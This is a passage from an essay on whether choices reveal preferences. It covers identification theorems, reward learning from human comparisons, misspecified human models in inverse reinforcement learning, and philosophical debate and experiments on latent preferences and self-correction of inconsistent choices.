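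Two such assumptions would be enough to identify Clara's preference. The first is that a dish's position doesn't affect how much she wants it. This rules out the rational and anti-rational explanations in the table, because both make her wants depend on position. She might still always prefer fruit, always prefer cake, or not care. The second is that customers take the dish they prefer when two stand side by side, so if Clara takes the fruit when it is next to the cake, she prefers fruit.

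Both assumptions are plausible, but nothing Clara does could prove either of them. The second treats one context as free of error, much as an economist does when taking the choosers' price for a mug as its true value. Similarly, Evans and colleagues' program can infer a preference from a walk to lunch because it allows for only a few kinds of error.

### When choices do reveal a preference

Several theorems state how much an observer has to assume. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) consider an experimenter who offers a man a series of paired options and records which he takes. They ask whether the rankings that fit his choices must converge to his true ranking as he makes more choices.

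Choices can fit more than one answer. Total indifference fits any set of choices, because an indifferent person might take either option. *Preference Identification* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, gives a subtler example, adapted here to cake. Suppose a man always prefers a larger slice, and an experimenter has offered him many sizes between no cake and a whole cake, but neither of those extremes. His choices so far also fit a ranking that puts no cake above a whole cake, drops steeply between no cake and a very small slice, and then rises with the size of the slice. More offers would rule out that ranking, but another with an even steeper drop would always fit.

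Chambers and colleagues prove that the rankings do converge on a single one under these main conditions:

- The man's ranking is complete and continuous, so that very small changes in the options do not cause sudden reversals.
- Wherever he ranks one option at least as high as another, some slight change to the two would make the first strictly better. This excludes total indifference.
- The experimenter considers only a limited class of rankings, and no series of rankings in the class can approach one outside it. This excludes the series with ever steeper drops.
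- The options on offer eventually come as close as one likes to every possible option, and the man compares every pair of those on offer.

They also allow for mistakes. If the experimenter draws the options at random and ties almost never occur, she can choose the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices. As the choices accumulate, her estimate approaches the man's true ranking, as long as he is more likely than not to take the option he prefers from each pair. She does not need to know how often or why he errs.

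This assumption about error is much weaker than prospect theory's, but context can easily violate it. Suppose Clara does prefer fruit, and the director puts cake in front seven days out of ten. She takes cake on those seven days, so the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices puts cake above fruit. If the director instead put fruit in front seven days out of ten, the same method would rank fruit first, so its result depends on the director's habits rather than Clara's preference.

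The kind of choice matters as well as the number. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a doctor in an emergency room who must decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let *c* be how bad she thinks it is to treat someone who isn't having one, and 1 − *c* how bad it is to miss one. If a patient has a probability *q* of having a heart attack, treatment has an expected cost of *c*(1 − *q*), and doing nothing has an expected cost of (1 − *c*)*q*. She should treat when

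(1 − *c*)*q* ≥ *c*(1 − *q*),

which simplifies to *q* ≥ *c*. If she treats a patient with a 25 percent chance of a heart attack but not one with a 15 percent chance, *c* lies between 0.15 and 0.25.

If every patient were either certainly having a heart attack or certainly not, all doctors would make the same decisions, and no number of cases would reveal *c*. Uncertain cases reveal it quickly. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can estimate *c* to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, after

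log(2/δ) / (*d*ε)

decisions, where *d* measures how common patients with a *q* close to *c* are. If patients' chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, *d* is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to be 95 percent sure of *c* to within 0.05.

An observer can recover *c* even if the doctor makes errors, but knowing what kind of error someone makes is more useful than knowing that the errors are small. For example, the doctor may look only at blood pressure and heart rate and ignore other test results. An observer who knows this can recover *c* from a similar number of decisions. One who knows only that she ignores some of the data can still recover *c* under further conditions, though this usually takes many more decisions. But if the observer knows only that her decisions are nearly as good as possible, even an unlimited number of them may leave *c* undetermined.

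Machine learning researchers often show people two short clips of a robot or program at work, ask which is better, and infer a reward function from the answers. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show that how much the answers reveal can depend on how people judge the clips. Most methods assume that people prefer the clip with the larger total reward, apart from random errors.

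Suppose a program can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the program should take it. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5, and the program should play safe. With either prize, someone who compares outcomes without error ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, so their answers can't show whether the program should gamble.

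Knox and colleagues propose that people may instead judge how good the decisions in a clip were. With a prize of 11, such a person prefers both clips of the gamble, even the one that ends in a loss, to the clip of playing safe. With a prize of 9, they prefer the safe clip to both. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind always reveal which courses of action are best, provided people can recognise the best decision when they see it. When the researchers asked people to compare clips from a simple delivery game, their model predicted the answers better than total reward did.

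Random slips can make choices based on total reward more informative about the gamble. If people slip more often when two outcomes are close in value, an observer who knows how the slip rate depends on the gap in value can work out the gap from the slip rate. But slips do not always help. Suppose a program loses one point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. If it gained a point per step instead, it would avoid the goal for as long as it could. Yet the difference in total reward between any two clips of the same length would be the same under both rules, so people comparing those clips would give the same answers and slip equally often.

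### When the model of error is slightly wrong

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that every method of learning a reward function contains a model of the person who produced the data. No such model is exactly right, so it matters how much harm a small error does.

Suppose Laidlaw and Russell's doctor treats everyone with at least a 10 percent chance of a heart attack. An observer who assumes that she weighs probabilities correctly infers that *c* is 0.1, which means she thinks missing a heart attack is nine times as bad as treating someone needlessly. But if she distorts probabilities as in the Allais example, with γ at 0.61, she gives a 10 percent chance a weight of about 0.19 and a 90 percent chance a weight of about 0.71. Then *c* is about 0.21, and she thinks missing a heart attack is only about four times as bad as treating someone needlessly.

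Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result applies where actions vary continuously, as when someone steers a car. Whatever the observer's model and data, an arbitrarily small difference between the model and the person's true behaviour could lead her to infer a badly wrong reward function. However, the proof relies on a contrived person who departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data.

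The encouraging result requires both the person and the model to respond smoothly to changes in reward. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead them to prefer vanilla. Under this condition, the expected error in the reward function is at most proportional to the error in the model. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition. But in their simulations and with data from real people, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward function.

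In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before those models lead to faulty conclusions. They treated two reward functions as either equivalent or not. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the size of the error and concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

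They also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the numerical distance between two reward functions. Suppose Clara's true scores are 0.01 for fruit and 0 for cake, and an observer infers 0 for fruit and 0.01 for cake. The numbers are almost the same, but the observer would bring her the wrong lunch every time. Skalse and Abate instead count two reward functions as close when it would be safe to act on one in place of the other. Hong and colleagues' guarantee is less reassuring by that standard, because a small numerical error can reverse a ranking.

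A bias can even help an observer who understands it. Hong and colleagues cite a study by Chan and co-authors, who found that knowing what kind of irrationality a person has can make their reward function easier to infer than that of someone who chooses perfectly. Alice's stop at the doughnut shop, for example, put an upper limit on how much more she valued the vegetarian café. But the observer usually has to learn about the bias from something other than the person's choices. Shah and co-authors tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour across similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

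### Watching and intervening

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether an AI system could detect a bias by watching what a user chooses. In their model, the user chooses repeatedly among options that succeed at unknown rates, and learns from experience which ones to favour. The system sees the choices but not how they turn out.

Suppose the options are four restaurants, and a biased diner recognises only 75 percent of good meals as good and mistakes 15 percent of bad meals for good ones. If a share μ of a restaurant's meals are good, the share that seem good to her is

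0.75μ + 0.15(1 − μ).

With the success rates from one of Biechy and colleagues' simulations, this gives:

| Restaurant | Meals that are good | Meals that seem good to her |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 27% |
| B | 50% | 45% |
| C | 60% | 51% |
| D | 35% | 36% |

Imagine an unbiased diner in another town, where the shares of good meals really are 27, 45, 51 and 36 percent. If the two diners start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way, they are equally likely to make any given series of choices, however long it is. An observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which diner is biased. In simulations, the researchers' classifiers were right about half the time.

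Both of these diners will come to favour restaurant C, which is the best in either town. But the proof also covers a diner who perceives 30 percent of good meals and 80 percent of bad meals as good. She comes to favour the worst restaurant, and an observer who assumes she is unbiased will conclude it is the best. An observer who could also see how the meals turned out could tell the biased diner from the unbiased one.

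Biechy and colleagues then let the observer intervene to detect a different bias. Under confirmation bias, the more a user trusts an option, the more likely they are to perceive its failures as successes. The observer makes the trusted option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon gives up on it, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to separate the two types of user almost completely. In another version, users chose freely and the option failed only when they chose it. This took 27 rounds, but unbiased users saw only about 10 failures on average.

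The test can't detect a bias that makes the diner miss some good meals but never mistake a bad one for good, because a forced failure looks the same to her as to an unbiased diner. Nobody has yet proved whether observation alone could detect confirmation bias. The users in these simulations were all programs, and Biechy and colleagues say that even 16 failures would be far too disruptive for real people. They would prohibit fabricated outcomes and run such tests only with consent and when little is at stake.

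An intervention can be honest, as it was when the cashier pointed out the fruit that Ana had missed. But if Clara has seen both dishes and simply takes the one in front, the cashier has no fact to point out.

### The preference that the theorems assume

The theorems that make recovery possible assume there is something fixed to find. Laidlaw and Russell's doctor has a single value of *c*, Knox and colleagues' comparisons come from a single reward function, and Biechy and colleagues' users all want the option that succeeds most often. Suppose a doctor starts treating patients at a 20 percent chance of a heart attack when their charts describe the risk of death, but at 30 percent when the charts describe the chance of survival. No single *c* fits her decisions, and we cannot use the theorem to determine whether she has one attitude that the wording distorts, two attitudes, or no settled attitude.

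Chambers and colleagues come closest to doing without this assumption. Their theorem for choices without error doesn't require the man to have a ranking in mind. If the experimenter can always find a ranking in her chosen class that fits his choices so far, then exactly one ranking in the class fits all of them, and he chooses as if he were following it. But their model allows only one choice from each pair of options, so it can't account for a customer who takes cake from one display and fruit from another unless the experimenter counts one of those choices as a mistake.

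A poor fit does not show that a person has no preference. If no combination of ranking and error fits the person's choices, one of the observer's assumptions must be false, but it could be the assumption about error. By Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, an observer who is willing to change the assumed decision procedure can still attribute any preference to the person, even if the person never had one.

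## Ask whether flawless reasoning would give one ranking

Any set of choices will fit some preference, so choices alone cannot show that a person has one. But if a latent preference is what error-free choices would reveal, we can imagine someone who never makes errors and ask whether context would still affect their choices.

### SuperReasoner in the cafeteria

In *Nudge*, Sunstein and Thaler accuse their opponents of believing that people have the mind of Albert Einstein, the memory of an IBM computer and the willpower of Mahatma Gandhi. Real people lack these abilities, which may seem to explain why their choices depend on context. Infante and colleagues test this explanation with a thought experiment.

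Joe is an ordinary cafeteria customer who chooses between cream cake and fruit by taking whichever is in front, and he would pay a little extra for it. SuperReasoner is a copy of Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He also knows everything in every publication and database, but has the same feelings as Joe. By Sunstein and Thaler's definition, SuperReasoner's choices reveal Joe's latent preferences. If SuperReasoner also takes whatever is in front, the cafeteria director cannot use his choices to decide how to arrange the counter.

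SuperReasoner's powers would correct some mistakes Joe might make. If Joe had overlooked the fruit, SuperReasoner would see it. If Joe thought the fruit was better but gave in to the cake, SuperReasoner would resist. It is less clear what those powers would change if Joe had seen both dishes, knew what was in them and had not decided that either was better.

### Whether cake in front is the same option as cake behind

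Infante and colleagues give one reason why the display might still sway SuperReasoner, drawing on Michael Bacharach's work on how people frame decisions. On some days, Joe may see his choice as one between "the cake at the front" and "the apple at the back", and he takes the cake. On others, he may see it as one between "the apple at the front" and "the cake at the back", and he takes the apple. His choices conflict only if an economist counts the cake at the front and the cake at the back as the same option, and likewise for the apple.

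Decision theory restricts how a rational person may choose among options, but it does not determine which options count as the same. Bacharach wrote that it has "no unproblematically given 'same things'". If being rational only means obeying decision theory, SuperReasoner can rationally prefer whichever food is in front.

This argument is too broad, because it would excuse any inconsistency. By Broome's test, the two cakes are different options only if their place on the counter is a good reason to prefer one, and Joe would probably agree that it is not. (He might disagree if the cakes at the front were fresher, but then his reason would be freshness.) If he agrees, the two cakes are the same option by his own judgement, and under Hausman's definition he cannot prefer cake only when it is in front. Infante and colleagues accept that Bacharach's argument has less force against Hausman, but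 they have another that works even if position is irrelevant.

### When the reasons do not settle it

SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If some formula combined health and enjoyment into a single score, he could apply it. But Infante and colleagues know of no argument that such a formula must exist. Without such a formula, SuperReasoner may be unable to conclude that the cake is better, that the fruit is better, or that they are equally good, even though he has all the relevant information.

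He still has to eat something, and like Joe he feels drawn to whichever dish is in front. His self-control would stop him from acting against his judgement, but he hasn't judged either dish to be better. Infante and colleagues argue that he would break no rule of sound reasoning by taking cake today and fruit tomorrow. His choices would then depend on context even though he has no context-dependent preferences, because he has no preference between the two dishes.

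Such a gap is not a tie, as the example of Ana's free biscuit showed. *The precision fallacy* (Thoma 2026) gives a similar example. A woman is comparing a small flat near the countryside with a medium-sized one in a building closer to work. She may be sure that the largest flat in that building is better than the small one, but her attitudes may not determine exactly how large a flat there must be to be better.

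She could try a simple rule, such as choosing the flat that is better in more respects. Thoma shows where that can lead:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

D beats C on size and commute, E beats D on size and nature, and C beats E on commute and nature. A computer could apply the rule without error and never arrive at a ranking. To break the cycle, the woman needs to know how many minutes of commuting an extra square metre is worth to her, and she may never have had an answer.

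### If a rational person must have a complete ranking

One could insist that a perfectly rational person ranks every pair of options, because a preference must justify each choice. SuperReasoner would then have to rank cake and fruit even if he had no reason to favour either. He might pick fruit by tossing a coin and choose it every time after that, wherever it was displayed.

This would make his choices independent of context, but he would have invented the ranking rather than discovered it. The director wanted to know what Joe prefers, and she cannot learn that from an imaginary person's coin toss. Thoma calls this the precision fallacy. Even if people ought to have precise preferences, economists cannot measure their welfare as if they already had them, because there may be several equally good ways to make vague preferences precise.

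Savage's response to the Allais gambles shows how someone might settle on a ranking. He had first chosen Gambles 1 and 4, which broke his own axioms. To decide which choice to change, he rewrote the gambles as a draw from 100 numbered lottery tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
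| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Savage ignored tickets 12 to 100 because, in each situation, they pay the same whichever gamble he chooses. That left a choice between $500,000 for sure and a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the sure money, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He felt he had "corrected an error".

Infante and colleagues point out that Savage added a third choice to the original two and used it to decide between them, because he was more confident about it. They see nothing wrong with that, but they see no reason to think it led him to the only correct answer.

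One reason to doubt it is that Savage's third choice includes a sure prize, so it may trigger the same attraction to certainty that makes people choose Gamble 1. The woman in the earlier example gets 1.3 times as much utility from $2,500,000 as from $500,000, and she distorts probabilities as Tversky and Kahneman estimated. She gives a 10 in 11 chance a weight of about 0.72, so the gamble is worth about 0.94 times as much to her as the sure prize. Savage's method would therefore make her consistent by leading her to Gambles 1 and 3, whereas correcting her probability weights made her consistent by leading her to Gambles 2 and 4.

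### Money pumps

A money pump might seem to force Joe to have a ranking. The director could keep moving the dish Joe doesn't have to the front and charge him ten cents for each swap.

But Joe can protect himself by refusing to swap once he has chosen, which doesn't require him to rank the two dishes. Infante and colleagues give the example of a person who never trades. If you give her a mug, she won't trade it for $5, and if you give her $5, she won't trade it for a mug. Nobody can exploit her, yet no context-independent ranking of mugs and money explains what she does.

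Thoma is more sympathetic to these arguments. Someone who keeps changing her mind about two flats will lose money if the estate agent charges a fee each time, so she has a reason to stick to one ranking. Thoma is willing to grant that rationality requires this. But the woman would avoid the fees equally well by settling on either flat, so an economist cannot use the argument to work out which one she prefers.

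### Slow thinking and long deliberation

Some psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, reflective thinking (System 2). Sunstein and Thaler organise their account of people's errors around this distinction. Infante and colleagues suspect that Sunstein and Thaler think of the inner rational agent as System 2. On this view, Joe would reach for the dish in front when thinking automatically, but would know which dish he really prefers when he reflected.

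Infante and colleagues reply that slow, reflective thinking need not produce a complete, context-independent ranking. They add that automatic thinking evolved first, so it must once have guided behaviour on its own. Reflective thinking, they argue, came later, perhaps to help with difficult problems, and may not be able to make every decision by itself. This second argument is speculative, because a capacity that evolved to help with decisions might still be able to make them alone. But anyone who identifies the inner rational agent with System 2 has to show that reflective thinking can do this.

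They find two-system models reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. They are more sceptical when economists apply them to everyday inconsistencies. In one such model, students in experiments are so cautious about risk because a typical student has limited her own access to cash in order to control her spending.

Unlimited attention would not give SuperReasoner a ranking either. He could notice everything about the cake and the fruit and still have to decide how much each thing matters. Giving everything equal weight doesn't work, because the result depends on how considerations are counted. In Sugden's example of a choice between an apple and a Mars bar, the apple gets more credit if health and slimness count as two considerations than if they count as one.

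Thinking for longer does not help either. Sugden discusses a model by the psychologists Busemeyer and Townsend in which a person's attention moves back and forth between possible outcomes until she leans far enough towards one option to choose it. In his example, Jane is moving to a city for a temporary job and must choose between buying a home there and renting. Nobody knows whether house prices will rise or fall. She leans towards buying when she thinks about a rise and towards renting when she thinks about a fall.

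Suppose buying would be worth 10 points more to her than renting if prices rose, and 12 points less if they fell. If she thinks about a rise 60 percent of the time, her average leaning is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2,

which favours buying. If she thinks about each equally often, it is

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1,

which favours renting. The longer she deliberates before deciding, the more reliably she will make the choice that her average leaning favours. But Sugden sees no reason why the share of time she happens to spend thinking about a rise should make buying correct.

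He concludes that psychologists can explain why people choose as they do in each context without calling any of the choices correct. This does not prove that no choice is correct. The same mental processes might explain all of a child's answers to sums, right and wrong, and 7 + 5 would still be 12. But the standard for a sum does not depend on how the child thinks. Latent preferences are supposed to be a person's own judgements, so they have no such independent standard.

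### Joe at the mirror

Hausman replied that we can sometimes tell what Joe prefers without imagining a perfect reasoner inside him. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes this as evidence that Joe values health and appearance more than the pleasure of sweets, and therefore prefers fruit. Joe could confirm or dispute this account.

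Infante and colleagues answer by describing Joe more fully. He cares about his health and appearance, but also about small pleasures, such as a creamy cake when he is hungry. He admires people who keep their resolutions, but he also thinks spontaneity has a place in life. He has to decide only whether to eat this cake today, not whether health matters more than pleasure in general. How he weighs these things depends on what he is attending to.

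In the cafeteria, with cake in front of him, Joe chooses it over fruit. Later, when he is no longer hungry and sees his waistline in the mirror, he deeply regrets it. But if he had brought only enough money for the fruit, he might have regretted eating that while he was still in the cafeteria. To call the cake a mistake, Hausman has to assume that Joe's later judgement is the correct one.

Hausman and his critics may be describing different people. If Joe thinks he should take the fruit even as he reaches for the cake, he is like Thaler's guests, who wanted to stop eating the cashews, and his regret is good evidence that he prefers fruit. If he regrets the cake only when he looks in the mirror, his regret shows just that he judges differently then. In his example, Hausman does not say what Joe thinks at the counter.

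An unnamed advocate of behavioural welfare economics privately suggested to Infante and colleagues that one could ask Joe in which context he is most truly himself. They reply that his answer may also depend on context. He might say at the mirror that his true self is the one who resists cake, but say in the cafeteria that it is the one who enjoys life. Asking him which answer to trust raises the same problem, because his response may depend on where he is asked. The method works only if he gives the same answer in every context.

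Hausman also suggested running experiments that present the options without bias, but two methods with no obvious bias can give different answers. To find out which of two things Joe prefers, an experimenter could ask him to choose between them, or ask how much money each is worth to him and compare the amounts. For some kinds of options, the answers differ systematically, so Joe might choose one thing but put a higher price on the other. Psychologists can explain this by the different mental operations involved in choosing and pricing, but that doesn't settle whether his choice or his pricing reveals his preference.

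### Consistency without a reasoning process

Beck tries to defend purification without assuming any special reasoning process. He thinks the critics treat a preference as rational only if a person reached it by reasoning correctly. Philosophers also use "rational" for people whose beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, however they came to have them. Beck therefore defines Joe's purified preferences as those of an imaginary Joe who is fully consistent but otherwise as similar to the real Joe as possible.

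Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy and believes both that this requires choosing fruit over cake and that the choice is up to him. If he still intends to take the cake, his attitudes are inconsistent. Intending to take the fruit instead would make them consistent, whether or not Joe could have worked this out.

But Joe would also become consistent if he gave up his intention to stay healthy. Either way, he changes one intention, so it is not obvious which version is closer to the real Joe. Beck points out that giving up on health might conflict with many of Joe's other attitudes. If the two versions still seem equally close, Beck would decide between them using outside evidence about welfare, such as the general fact that health is good for people. He can do this because, like Hausman, he treats preferences only as evidence of welfare.

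The tie-breaker may help a doctor decide what is good for Joe, but it does not show that he prefers fruit. Beck's definition also provides no ranking when Joe's attitudes are already consistent. If Joe has no preference between cake and fruit and is happy to take whichever is in front, he has nothing to correct unless rationality requires a complete ranking.

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also argues that economists don't need to assume an inner rational agent. They can check whether preferences are well informed and consistent without knowing how people formed them. He adds that people are rarely too inconsistent for economists to reconstruct their informed preferences. For example, if some of a person's choices form a cycle, economists can often work from the choices that don't.

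This would help with a person who usually ranks things consistently and occasionally makes mistakes. It would help less with Joe, because always taking fruit and always taking cake are equally consistent, and he may be fully informed either way. Fumagalli allows for such cases by accepting a range of values instead of a single one, such as when the amount someone would pay varies with the frame. Accepting a range does not require assuming an inner rational agent, but it does not give the director a complete ranking.

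### Reasoning from what Joe cares about

Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, asks whether latent preferences are supposed to be in a person's mind already or are only what the person would prefer in better circumstances. If Joe already has latent preferences, he acts against his own better judgement whenever his choices are inconsistent. That is hard to believe of most people who choose the pair of Allais gambles that expected utility theory forbids. If latent preferences are only hypothetical, they may have little to do with what Joe wants now. Someone who knew everything might not want to read or learn, but that does not show that an ignorant person has no interest in books.

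Thoma proposes starting from what Joe cares about now, such as health, taste, cost and novelty. His latent preferences are those he would reach by reasoning perfectly about how well each dish serves these aims, without changing the aims. This explains how a preference can be mistaken by his own standards. Thoma imagines a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who avoids mince pies because he doesn't know that they contain no meat. If he takes a worse sweet instead, he has chosen badly by his own standards, even if he has never ranked the two.

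A simple calculation shows when such reasoning gives an answer. Suppose Joe scores three dishes out of 10 for enjoyment and health:

| Dish | Enjoyment | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | 9 | 2 |
| Fruit | 5 | 7 |
| Doughnut | 6 | 1 |

Let *w* be the weight he gives to health and 1 − *w* the weight he gives to enjoyment. The cake is then worth 9 − 7*w*, the fruit 5 + 2*w* and the doughnut 6 − 5*w*. The fruit is better than the cake if *w* is more than 4/9, or about 0.44, and better than the doughnut if *w* is more than 1/7, or about 0.14. The cake is better than the doughnut for any *w* from 0 to 1.

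Now suppose Joe's aims imply only that his weight on health, *w*, is between 0.3 and 0.6. Even with perfect reasoning, he could put the doughnut last but could not rank the fruit against the cake. If the display shifts his weight to 0.35 when the cake is in front and 0.55 when the fruit is, he will take whichever is in front, and neither choice will conflict with his aims. But if his aims imply that *w* is between 0.5 and 0.6, the fruit is better. He would then be making a mistake if the display lowered his weight to 0.35 and he took the cake.

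Thoma thinks people's aims are often vague in this way. She thinks SuperReasoner might still have to choose one weight and stick to it, rather than let the display decide. But an arbitrary choice would not make Joe's aims any more precise. She therefore rejects methods that give everyone a complete ranking and defends Bernheim and Rangel's method, which can leave options unranked. In her view, if a customer never takes liquorice, wherever it is displayed, this suggests his aims clearly favour the other sweets.

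Sugden answers that people's aims may depend on context as much as their choices do. In the calculation, Joe might be sure at the mirror that *w* is at least 0.5 and equally sure in the cafeteria that it is at most 0.4. Thoma would have him reason from his current aims, but then flawless reasoning would lead to fruit in one place and cake in the other. Sugden writes that "context-dependence goes all the way down", and cites as evidence Kahneman's observation that people overestimate the importance of whatever they are thinking about.

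That observation only partly supports Sugden. It shows that people's sense of what matters shifts with their attention. But saying that they overestimate something's importance assumes that it has a correct importance, which Sugden doubts. His point is less of a problem for Thoma than for someone who promises a complete ranking, because she can leave cake and fruit unranked when Joe's aims change. It is a bigger problem when she wants to call one of Joe's choices a mistake, because she then needs at least one aim that stays the same. The vegetarian has such an aim, because he avoids meat wherever he is.

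### How much the objection proves

Infante and colleagues claim only that there is no general reason to expect people to have context-independent latent preferences, not that nobody has them. SuperReasoner's choice depends on the display only because Infante and colleagues assume that his reasons leave cake and fruit unranked. If Joe's aims clearly favoured fruit, SuperReasoner would take the fruit wherever it stood, and Joe's choice of cake would be a mistake.

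The objection does show that we can't infer an error just because someone's choices depend on context. An economist who sees Joe take cake from one display and fruit from another cannot conclude that he reasoned badly either time. She needs evidence that he misunderstood something, acted against his own judgement, or has a steady aim that one of the dishes serves better. She has such evidence about Sunstein's Luke, who wants to take his heart medicine whatever the context, but not about Mary, who prefers whichever health plan she already has.

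## See whether people correct their own inconsistent choices

Savage redrew the Allais gambles as lottery tickets and then reversed one of his choices. He wrote that preferences, being subjective, cannot be wrong in one important sense, but that in a "more subtle sense they can be". If other people's inconsistent choices are errors in this sense, we would expect most people to revise them too once they notice the inconsistency.

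But a revised choice may reveal little about what someone preferred beforehand. Savage admitted that his original choices still attracted him, and he gave one up because he could not accept breaking his own theory. Different reasoning might have led him to keep Gamble 4 and give up Gamble 1. Infante and colleagues argue that his story shows at most that someone who accepts the axioms can settle on consistent preferences he is willing to live with.

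A person who revises an inconsistent choice may be correcting a mistake and returning to a preference they had all along. They may instead have had no settled preference and be forming one on the spot, or they may be doing what they think the experimenter wants. Knowing whether they would make the same revised choice whatever prompted them to reconsider helps tell these explanations apart.

### Arguments on both sides

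Savage's lottery-ticket argument relies on the sure-thing principle, which says that if two gambles pay the same on some tickets, those tickets should not affect the choice between them. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of the Allais gambles. People who broke the principle then read Savage's argument for it, while those who followed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. When everyone chose again, the most common response was still to break the principle. But the sample was small and the gambles were imaginary.

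Researchers later ran the experiment with 147 people in Germany, who knew that any of their choices might determine their pay:

| First choices | Argument they read | Switched sides afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people broke the principle | For the principle | 32 (53%) |
| 87 people followed the principle | Against the principle | 33 (38%) |

The number of people who broke the principle barely changed, from 60 to 61. An economist looking only at the first group would have concluded that more than half of the violations were errors. The same reasoning applied to the second group would imply that more than a third of the people who followed the principle were wrong to do so. A simpler explanation is that many people had no firm view and either argument could sway them.

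Deference to the experimenter probably doesn't explain all of this. If people had gone along with whatever they read, both arguments should have worked equally well, but Savage's persuaded a larger share of its readers.

The direction of the violations also matters. People can break the principle by being more cautious when a safe prize is on offer, as Allais thought reasonable, or by being less cautious then. The two patterns were about equally common before people heard the arguments. Afterwards, Allais's pattern was more common than before, with 50 people showing it, and only 11 showed the opposite one. People had heard a reason for Allais's pattern but none for the opposite, and many who had shown the opposite pattern dropped it when they thought again, as one would expect if it came from slips.

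### Two descriptions of one retirement plan

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) showed people their own conflicting choices without arguing for either side. They asked 596 Cornell University students to choose between imaginary investments that would determine how much they could spend each year after age 65.

Students chose among the same investments presented in several forms. One form was a tree, which might show an even chance of doing well by age 50 and then another even chance of doing well after that. Another form gave only the overall chances, such as a 25 percent chance of doing well both times. Expected utility theory requires the same choice in both forms. Of the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, 26 percent had at first chosen differently in the two forms.

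The researchers then put both choices on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in both or differently. Students who had chosen inconsistently could change either choice, both or neither. Across the six rules of this kind that the researchers tested, students made 22.4 percent of the possible inconsistent choices at the start of the first session and 8.4 percent at the end of the second. Cycles of preference fell from 38.1 percent of those possible to 5.3 percent.

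About half the time, the researchers asked students to reconsider a pair of choices that was already consistent. Students changed only 1.9 percent of these pairs, compared with 46 percent of the inconsistent ones, so they weren't changing their answers just because someone had asked about them. They might still have guessed that the researchers wanted consistent answers, since students who guessed this would also have left consistent pairs alone.

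The results for one of the six rules are better evidence against the explanation that students only wanted their answers to match. Students chose between a safe and a risky investment to make at age 50. One version showed only that choice, while another also showed, greyed out, the other ways their investments could have gone before then. Under the theory, those lost possibilities are irrelevant, but inconsistencies between the two versions did not become less common, however often students reconsidered. If students had only wanted their answers to match, they could have made them match here too. Some may really care how their outcome compares with the ones they missed.

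For the other rules, the results suggest that many students thought the description should not matter and had not noticed that it affected their choices. The results do not show which of the two choices was the mistake. Benjamin and colleagues found no systematic change in how cautious students were on average, though their estimates are imprecise. They also estimated that the random error in students' choices, meaning how far the choices scatter around a fixed attitude to risk, fell by 70 percent. But their model assumes that each student has such an attitude, so the estimate cannot show that it was there before the students reconsidered.

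### Accepting a rule and then breaking it

In the retirement study, students could judge a rule only through their own choices. Before showing participants any lotteries, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted to follow.

Coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. Under the rule of transitivity, for example, if a person chose the first lottery over the second and the second over the third, the experimenters would choose the first over the third for them. People who accepted a rule knew that the experimenters might use it to make a choice that determined their pay, while those who declined it would make that choice themselves.

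About 85 percent of people accepted each of six standard rules. Only about 10 percent accepted the opposite of any given rule, such as one that called for choosing the third lottery over the first, so people weren't simply accepting every rule they were shown. But those who accepted a standard rule broke it in their own choices at least as often as those who declined it.

In one set of choices, the lotteries were:

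| Lottery | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | $10 |
| Grey | 40% | $6 |
| White | 20% | $7 |

White is clearly worse than Black, so hardly anyone should choose it, but offering it can make Black look better. Someone might choose Black from all three but Grey when only Black and Grey are available. This breaks the rule that removing an unchosen option should not affect the choice between the others.

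The researchers showed people each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the lotteries they had chosen. People could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave the conflict in place. Across the 468 conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule 47 percent of the time, dropped the rule 13 percent of the time, and left the conflict in place 37 percent of the time. The results differed greatly between rules:

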